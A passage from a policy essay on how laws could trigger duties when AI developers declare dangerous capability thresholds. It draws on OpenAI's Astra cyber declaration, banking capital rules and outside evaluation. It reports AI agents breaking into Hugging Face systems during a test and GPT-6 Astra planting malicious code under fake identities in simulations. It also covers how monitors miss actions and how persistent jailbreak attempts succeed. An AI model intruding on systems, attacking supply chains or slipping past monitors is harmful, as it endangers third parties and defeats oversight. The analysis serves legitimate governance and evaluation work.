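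A bigger difference is that nuclear officials know how to respond to a notice. They can evacuate people, hand out potassium iodide and test the food supply. There is no agreed protective action for automated research, so an agency that received even a perfect notice would have to devise one. Nuclear emergencies also end, whereas a model keeps its capabilities, so a company would have to improve its safeguards to move to a lower rung.

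### How OpenAI declared Astra Critical

The Astra case is the nearest AI has come to a nuclear-style declaration, though it concerns cyberattacks, not research automation. It began in July, when OpenAI agents running on other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its research systems.

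Based on expert assessments and several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused some work with the model and promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing it. It also kept its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, on hold.

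OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. It formally declared Astra Critical four days later, on 1 September, and released the model on 3 September. So the most consequential decision about further development, restarting the run, came before the declaration.

The evidence for the declaration was strong but open to dispute. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted the score because the model might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

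OpenAI also had Astra attack widely used software under the supervision of experts, who gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

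Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its published examples of complete attacks on hardened software cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI deserves some credit for not arguing that two is too few to count as "many". If a statute copied that wording, another company could make that argument to avoid the Critical label.

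The released model came with several layers of safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The general version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* explains. Only a small group of testers got the advanced abilities at first.
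- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end many tasks that look unauthorised.

OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy systems. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Four outside firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found nothing serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks with its own automated search and says it has addressed them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested some of the model's abilities. But OpenAI's leadership decided whether all this was sufficient and didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

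### What the law required after the declaration

No published American law attached a new duty to the declaration, either for OpenAI or for any government agency.

Federal testing depended on agreements with developers. In May, NIST announced that these agreements allowed its centre CAISI to evaluate models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes these evaluations as voluntary, and the pre-release review under the June executive order is voluntary too. The Commerce Department could perhaps have restricted Astra through export controls, as it had restricted Anthropic's models in June, but it would not have needed a declaration to do so.

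California's SB 53 came closer, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a developer's own framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). But the Critical level is part of OpenAI's voluntary framework. Its compliance framework has separate risk tiers, which the company had not assigned to Astra. Declaring the model Critical therefore set no legal deadline in California, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have broken the law by failing to apply the safeguards it promises at that level. SB 53 also covers the reporting of serious incidents, but discovering a model's capabilities does not count as one.

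*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to respond to possible recursive self-improvement. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. A week before the declaration, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

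### What a trigger would have changed

The choice of event would have made a large difference to how much time officials had.

| Event in the clause | Date for Astra | Before the large training run restarted | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing not ruled out | 7 August | 21 days | 27 days |
| Crossing declared | 1 September | None (4 days too late) | 2 days |
| Release | 3 September | None (6 days too late) | None |

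If the developer had ten days to hand over its evidence and the agency had ten more to answer, the agency's deadline under a "not ruled out" trigger would have been 27 August, one day before the training run restarted. With a trigger based on the declaration, the deadline would have been 21 September, 18 days after the model became public.

For research automation, restarting training matters more than releasing the model. The notice should therefore state which training runs and internal uses the developer has paused and when it plans to resume them. The developer should also have to update the agency before resuming them. Even then, the 21 days in the table may be optimistic, since OpenAI faced no legal consequences when it announced its doubts.

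## Removing the incentive to set thresholds high or declare them late

OpenAI's August warning about Astra had no legal consequences, so it is a poor guide to what a company would do if a warning did have them. Under an escalation ladder, a developer that reports crossing a threshold takes on new duties, when it could have stayed silent and kept selling and training as before. A drafter can estimate how strong the incentive to stay silent is.

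### When declaring a crossing pays

A developer that cared only about money would declare a crossing if

C < p × F + L

C is the cost of the duties that follow. F is the penalty for concealment, and p is the probability that the authorities detect the concealment and impose the penalty. L is the other losses a company expects from concealment, such as employees resigning over it or customers leaving after a leak.

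Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one breach of its own framework, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

If a declaration leads to duties that hold back a tenth of those sales for 30 days, C is about $550 million. It would be lower if the company saved on computing, and higher if customers left for good. With a $1 million fine, staying silent would save the company about $549 million even if it were certain to be caught, unless L made up the difference. The decision to declare would then depend on the managers' conscience and their fear of embarrassment.

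Fines based on turnover change this. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. The table assumes that L is zero.

| Fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | At 25% | At 50% | Detection needed before declaring pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | Impossible |
| 1% of revenue ($680 million) | $68 million | $170 million | $340 million | 81% |
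| 3% of revenue ($2.04 billion) | $204 million | $510 million | $1.02 billion | 27% |
| 10% of revenue ($6.8 billion) | $680 million | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 8% |

If concealment would also cost the company $300 million in other ways, the 3% fine works at 12% detection instead of 27%.

A fixed fine, even a large one, does little to discourage lateness, because once the company has missed the deadline, it owes the same amount whether it declares tomorrow or next month. In this example, the company gains about $18.5 million for each day it waits. With a 25% chance of being detected, the fine would have to grow by at least $74 million a day to cancel that gain.

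The formula is more useful for testing a law than for predicting what a particular company will do, because real managers also have convictions about safety and may not know whether a model has crossed the threshold. A law is weak if it works only when managers ignore several hundred million dollars.

### High thresholds, insensitive tests and generous readings

The formula describes a company that knows it has crossed its threshold. A company can also avoid crossing it, or avoid finding out.

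The simplest way for a company to delay its duties is to set the threshold high. If the pace of AI progress doubled every six months, as in the earlier example, a company would meet OpenAI's fivefold speed test about 11 months after Anthropic's twofold test, because it would need about eight months to reach the faster pace and another three to sustain it. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, avoiding duties that cost a tenth of sales for 11 months would be worth about $6.2 billion. The company would have concealed nothing, so the expected penalty would be zero however large the fine.

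A company can also choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a crossing. It then has no damaging results to hide, so a penalty for concealment won't apply unless the law also penalises poor testing. Changing one setting can be enough. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for an xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. A developer with a limit of 50% could therefore pass the model by testing it only with reasoning turned on.

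A company can also run good tests but interpret the results in its own favor. This leaves the most evidence, including scores, drafts and staff objections, so better detection helps most here.

### Pressure at Anthropic

In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. People generally understood the next thresholds for AI research and for weapons to require security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

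Karnofsky has an interest in this account, since he used the pressure as one of his arguments for the rewrite. But the account is unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it more believable. His assurance about the calls themselves is weaker evidence, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it.

The same policy had an earlier threshold with much lighter duties. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, the third level of its safety scale, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of models helping novices build chemical or biological weapons was low. The duties included better security and strong defences against jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics. Meeting them took a lot of work from many teams but was achievable without stopping training. Karnofsky believes that the policy got Anthropic to build defences it would not otherwise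 have had. In this single case of one company under one policy, Anthropic declared early when C was moderate, but felt pressure not to declare when C was enormous.

His remedy was to lower C. He argues that a company can report on its risks more honestly if it hasn't attached excessive consequences to certain conclusions. GovAI summarises the same argument, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare thresholds met, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. In November, nine months after the rewrite dropped the implied pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold. The formula predicts this, but this case doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's models had also improved and the threshold was worded differently. The remedy also has an obvious drawback, which is that a declaration with few consequences is easier to make partly because it achieves less.

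### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025), in a framework dated 20 August, set a numerical condition for deploying a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, reports a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released it anyway.

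xAI says in the card that the result raises no serious concern because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That might be a fair reason to set a separate limit for coding models, but the framework doesn't include one. xAI also acknowledges that it ran the test because the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model. The card doesn't mention the limit of 1 in 2.

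This was a generous reading rather than concealment, since xAI published the number that revealed the breach. Anyone could find it by comparing two documents. The watchdog AI Lab Watch did so, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported it in the week California's governor signed SB 53. Detection was therefore nearly certain, but there was no fine, and embarrassment alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent the breach. A precise limit makes a breach easy to prove, but someone still has to impose a penalty for it.

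A precise limit can also be based on the wrong measure. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If a law rewarded companies for setting numerical limits, some would probably choose limits that are easy to meet or irrelevant to the risk. The xAI case is also more than a year old, and xAI (2026) published a newer framework in June. Because the case concerned a limit on behaviour, it is only indirect evidence about capability thresholds.

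### Declarations made out of caution

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 and OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 are both evidence against a purely cynical view of developers. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the threshold, but each acted because it couldn't rule that out, and accepted real burdens in doing so. Anthropic may have acted unnecessarily. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

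These cases suggest that L can be large, or that managers care about more than money. Both cases also fit the formula, because Anthropic's duties were achievable, and OpenAI acted weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when a second incident would have been very damaging.

These cases don't show how often companies stay silent, because cautious declarations make the news while a crossing that a company never declares leaves no public record. The behavior of two careful companies is also weak evidence of how a third would act. Banking has much better data on how firms report on themselves when the answer costs them money.

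### How German banks reported their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans, and banks usually want to hold less. In 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

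*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German banks' use of their own models to calculate capital requirements. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models gradually, one loan portfolio at a time, so during the transition a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

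This allowed a comparison between banks that had lent to the same firm. Each bank had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year, but the estimate might affect only one bank's capital. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower when they determined capital, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5% for a typical loan. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

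The banks charged higher interest on the risky loans, so they seem to have known about the risk. The gap was also widest where banks gained most from underreporting: at banks short of capital, at banks with large loan books, and on loans to safe borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saved a lot of capital.

Behn and colleagues don't allege outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the banks did not significantly cut their default estimates for existing loans. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A company can apparently drift towards convenient answers without anyone deciding to lie, so Karnofsky's assurance settles little.

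Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models, and banks had to validate them each year. An AI regulator should therefore not expect honest results just because it approved a developer's test methods in advance. The interest rates suggest that it would be more useful to compare what a developer tells its regulator with what it tells investors and what its budget assumes. For example, a developer may tell its regulator that AI has not greatly accelerated its research, but tell investors something else or have a budget that assumes otherwise.

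Bias would be harder to detect at a frontier AI developer than at a bank. Banks make thousands of loans, and defaults eventually show who was wrong, whereas a developer makes only a few threshold decisions a year and sees no outcome as clear as a default. The German results are therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

### Graded penalties for a bank's own errors

International banking rules contain a penalty that doesn't require proof of bad faith. A bank estimates a daily loss that its trading business should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three larger losses, which regulators call exceptions. The Basel Committee, which writes these rules, sorts the results into three zones in its *Internal models approach*.

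| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on the bank's risk figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00, or the supervisor may disallow the model |

The Basel Committee considered a single pass mark and rejected it, because no cut-off would avoid both rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds of each error, comparing an accurate model with one that produces exceptions three times as often as it should.

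| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Accurate models wrongly rejected | Bad models wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 77.9% |

Zones let a supervisor respond mildly to weak evidence and firmly to strong evidence, but the penalties are probably too small. Suppose a bank understates its risk by about 12%, so that its losses exceed its risk figure on two days in 100 instead of one. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, the Committee's probabilities imply an average multiplier of about 1.66, compared with 1.53 for an honest bank. The bank would still need about 4% less capital than if it had been honest, because it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge*, a study of the earlier Basel II rules, also found this penalty too weak to cushion banks against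 large losses.

### A minimum below the models

Regulators later limited how much a bank could gain from its own models. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank also calculates its risk with a standard method, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard result. In the Committee's example, the bank's models give a total of 76 and the standard method gives 140, so the bank must use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5.

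Optimistic estimates gain the bank nothing below the minimum, but the old incentive remains above it. The Committee planned to phase the minimum in from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. By then the minimum should determine the requirement for almost a quarter of banks, compared with 6% at the end of 2021, according to Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*.

The minimum has proved politically fragile. In March 2026, American regulators proposed a new capital system for the largest banks that would, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), eliminate the current advanced approaches, which rely on banks' own models. But Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the package, objects in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that it rejects the minimum and makes the standard result a cap on capital for trading risk. A bank's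 own model could then lower its requirement but never raise it above the standard figure. A state minimum for AI thresholds could likewise become a cap if developers persuaded a legislature that nobody should have to do more than the minimum requires.

### Letting the firm name its own figure

The declaration formula closely resembles a scheme that Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, two Federal Reserve economists, developed in the 1990s. The Federal Reserve requested public comment on it in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would state how much capital it was setting aside for trading losses over the next few months, and would pay a penalty if its losses exceeded that amount. The regulator wouldn't need to approve a model, because the penalty would give the bank a reason to choose a realistic figure.

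The bank would add capital until the cost of one more dollar equalled the penalty it expected to avoid. Suppose a dollar of capital costs 2 cents over the period, and the fine is $2 for every dollar of loss above the commitment. The bank stops adding capital when the chance of exceeding its commitment is 1%, because 1% of $2 is 2 cents. If the fine is $4, the bank stops at 0.5%. The regulator can therefore use the fine to set how cautious the bank is, without knowing how risky the trades are.

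The Federal Reserve set out conditions for the pre-commitment approach to work. The penalty should grow with the amount by which a bank's loss exceeds its commitment. Banks must be reasonably certain that they will have to pay, so a supervisor shouldn't waive a penalty just because it would hurt one bank. The approach fails for a bank close to insolvency, which has little reason to fear a fine it will never pay. In *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) modelled how the scheme would interact with deposit insurance, which also affects how much risk banks take. Regulators never adopted the approach.

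The scheme needs a recorded outcome, such as a trading loss in the accounts, but a doubling in the pace of research from automation leaves no such record. The insolvency problem applies more directly, because a developer that is running out of money, or that believes automated research will soon make it unbeatable, may not care about a fine two years away.

### Making an early declaration cheap

Lowering C is the easiest change for a legislature to make. Rungs 1 and 2 of the illustrative ladder require only reporting and outside evaluators, which might cost a large developer $20 million in staff time and disruption. But managers will also count the expected cost of later rungs. If letting evaluators in creates an even chance of being moved to rung 3, the company will add half the cost of rung 3 to the $20 million.

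Part of that $550 million cost, say $350 million, is business lost to competitors. If the ladder puts comparable developers on the same rung, rung 3 costs only $200 million. The table uses the 3% fine and again sets L at zero.

| What a declaration brings | Cost of declaring | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rung 3 at once | $550 million | 27% |
| Rung 2 and nothing more | $20 million | 1% |
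| Rung 2, with an even chance of rung 3 | $295 million | 14% |
| The same, with equal duties for competitors | $120 million | 6% |

Cheap first rungs help, but less than they seem to, and treating competitors equally helps almost as much. If the fine were $1 million, none of these designs would work, not even the one that costs $20 million.

A statute can further lower C, the cost of declaring, by protecting a developer that reports early. The company could keep its existing internal uses of the model while the agency reviews the evidence, and owe no fine for problems it discloses in the notice. It could also get time to phase in the rung 3 safeguards. If these protections halved C, they would also halve the probability of detection needed to deter late declarations. The drawback is that a dangerous model would run with incomplete safeguards during the phase-in, so the phase-in should be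 short and exclude the most urgent measures, such as security for the model's weights.

Protection should cover only what the notice discloses. Otherwise a company could get immunity for all its models by sending a vague notice about each one. Equal duties also create a small risk of abuse, since a company with its safeguards already in place could declare early to burden its rivals. That risk seems tolerable because a company would need to have its safeguards ready to gain from declaring early.

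### A state floor for thresholds and tests

A state floor affects a company that has set its threshold too high, while cheap rungs and larger fines do not. If the law barred developers from setting thresholds above a doubled pace of progress, the $6.2 billion gain from using a fivefold test would disappear. The company would have a crossing to declare, and the rest of the formula would begin to apply.

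A floor would also give a company that can no longer move its threshold more reason to choose a weak test or read the results generously, as the German banks did with their estimates. The floor should therefore cover testing too. For example, if a developer gets different results with different settings, the worst result should count. Under that rule, Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate would have been 63%.

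The government's lack of its own threshold for research automation remains a difficulty. A rough floor would rule out the most extreme choices without settling where the danger begins. The banking minimum is similarly crude, since 72.5% limits how far a bank's models can depart from the standard method and is not an estimate of the right amount of capital.

### Penalties that grow with the delay

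The penalty for declaring a threshold crossing late should grow daily from the date when competent testing would have revealed the crossing. Otherwise a company could delay the penalty by delaying its tests. Judging what competent testers would have found involves hindsight, so the fine for an honest mistake should be much lower than the fine when staff had the result and managers ignored it.

Graded penalties like Basel's could deal with honest mistakes and slow drift, but a developer makes too few threshold decisions for them to work directly. Suppose an honest developer underestimates its models in 10% of assessments and a biased one does so in 30%. If a regulator checks ten independent assessments per developer and penalises three or more underestimates, it will penalise 7% of honest developers and miss 38% of biased ones.

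The regulator could get more data by asking for many small forecasts. Before outside evaluators test a model, the developer could predict whether it will complete each of 100 research tasks. With the same error rates and a cut-off of 20 errors, both kinds of mistake fall below 1%. Errors on similar tasks would tend to occur together, so the real figures would be higher. The forecasts would show whether the developer tends to underestimate its models, but not whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the developer does tend to underestimate them, the regulator has good reason to look harder at its next "not crossed" finding.

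The size of the fine matters less than whether companies expect to pay it. If a government hesitates to punish a company it considers strategically important, and would impose a fine of 10% of revenue in only one detected case in five, the company can expect to pay an average of 2% of revenue per detected case. An automatic 3% fine would therefore be a stronger deterrent.

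## Checking whether a threshold has been crossed and the safeguards work

A fine for declaring a threshold crossing late deters a company only if outsiders can discover the crossing. They have to check whether the company measured the capability properly, whether it interpreted the result fairly, and whether the promised safeguard exists and works. These three checks require different access and different people.

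| Check | Access | Skills | Records | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The strongest version of the model, without safeguards, and enough computing power to test it hard | Designing tests and drawing out a model's full ability | Settings, failed runs, and which version the company tested | The model does something in use that it couldn't do in tests |
| Reading | The staff who ran the tests and the managers who decided | Expertise in the risk, and close reading of the framework | Drafts, dissent, and the pass mark as it stood before the test | The company explains a result away after seeing it |
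| Safeguard | The live systems, with permission to attack them | Security testing | Monitoring logs, alerts, and what staff did about them | Nobody notices a violation that the evaluator planted |

### Measuring the capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, produced the best recent example of an outside measurement. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weak route, so a model had to find its own way in.

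| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were only 75%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But all twelve runs used the same network, so the result may not hold on others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials.

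The AI Security Institute (AISI) also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That is the right choice for measuring a capability, because a thief with a model's weights could remove the safeguards too. But the result doesn't measure how much the public version would help an attacker.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than Astra's success. The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that Sol might have broken in with more time, different prompting or more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, where the test stopped. A developer that wants to rule out a crossing should therefore have to show that more tokens no longer raise the score. Models may also behave differently when they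 recognise a test.

A government that uses a private firm's test also adopts the firm's judgment of which tasks are difficult. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. If a statute set a rung at "solves a third of Hard challenges", Astra would cross it despite solving less than a third of the Medium ones.

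The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, four days before OpenAI published the model's system card. An agency with ten days to answer a notice could wait for a test that short if the test already exists. The Astra models beat the Zero Energy network the first time AISI used it, so the institute needs a harder one before the next notice arrives. Evaluators also need good security. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during its cyber testing, and in October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

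### Reading the result

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Whether Google kept that promise is disputed. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes an exchange between Google and the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Asked again, it added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher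 infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The inference is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Google may also have kept its promise, since the framework calls for evaluations and Google says it did some. Still, a score that nearly triples is a material increase on any ordinary reading, so Google's first answer looks weak. Digital fingerprints, which software can compute for each version of a model, could settle most of this. If developers had to file the fingerprints of the version they tested and the version they released, an examiner could compare the two in minutes.

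Other disputes are about what the wording means. OpenAI defended its safeguards for another model that month by calling its own framework "ambiguous", and Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a disagreement before a model is released. The best protection is for the developer to write down, before the test, which results would count as crossing the threshold. An agency could also give the same evidence to two evaluators without telling them the developer's conclusion. If both disagree with the developer, the developer has probably interpreted the result in its own favor, but if they disagree with each other, the threshold's wording is more likely the problem.

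### Testing the safeguard

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. Checking only that the monitoring existed would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

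An evaluator has to check how much activity a monitor covers as well as how accurate it is. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions it sees, but sees only 80% of what the agents do, will catch about 79% of harmful actions overall. It also takes many trials to show that a monitor is highly accurate. If an evaluator plants 100 harmful actions and the monitor catches them all, it could still be missing 3% of such actions, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 100 about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the monitor misses no more than 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 catches in a row.

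A safeguard's headline figure can also overstate how well it stops someone who keeps trying. Astra's refusal rate is 91.5%, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. To address this, OpenAI also sets a stricter limit on what Astra will do for accounts it considers high-risk. An evaluator should therefore measure how often a persistent attacker gets through all the safeguards combined.

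The choice of scenario matters at least as much. GPT-6 Astra attacked none of the decoys that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but it did worse in a different scenario used by the British institute. In 29.2% of the institute's simulations, it carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented fake identities and pushed the code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Both results can be correct. A developer naturally tests for the accident it has just had, which is a good reason to let someone else choose the next scenario.

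### Who has access now

In the United States, CAISI's evaluations still depend on voluntary agreements. Companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and they grant it one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Evaluators with access only to releases would miss a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

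The companies' frameworks leave them similar freedom. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for them "when available and feasible". Anthropic's planned outside review of its risk reports would only partly fill this gap, because a reviewer who sees only the report can judge the company's reasoning but can't check the measurements or test the safeguards by attacking them.

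In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised.

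An earlier visit to OpenAI shows how much the terms matter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and an explanation to the evaluator whenever a developer refuses access. They would send serious unresolved concerns to the company's board first and to government only if other mechanisms fail. An escalation ladder needs such concerns to reach government sooner, since the agency can't move a company to another rung based on a finding it hasn't received.

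Evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar developers from owning an evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or paying it according to its findings. These rules address financial ties to developers and would do little to satisfy critics who object to an evaluator's beliefs. The letter also calls for several evaluators who publish their disagreements, which would do more to address that objection.

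### California's laws on assessors and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that OpenAI had publicly backed. One of them, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and will convene working groups to identify safety standards.

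The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted audits by people who had worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months.

The two laws should make it easier to find a qualified assessor, but a voluntary framework can't force a developer to give one access. SB 813 also became less ambitious in the legislature. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more advanced standards. The senator's summary of the final law mentions no commission. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on access by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.

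Ziosi and twelve co-authors examine how California should carry out SB 53 in a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They call the law's approach "trust but verify": companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. They conclude that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. That seems right, because for now the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The supply of experts is a constraint. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

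### Examiners who stay inside the company

The unsigned November proposal for a government hazard scale would permanently station federal examiners inside AI companies. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site government inspectors. ARI describes how this might work at an AI developer, using an imaginary company called Unicorn. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it deploys its newest model internally. By then, the resident examiners have known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then comes to test the model. Its members specialise in one kind of risk and test for it at every covered developer.

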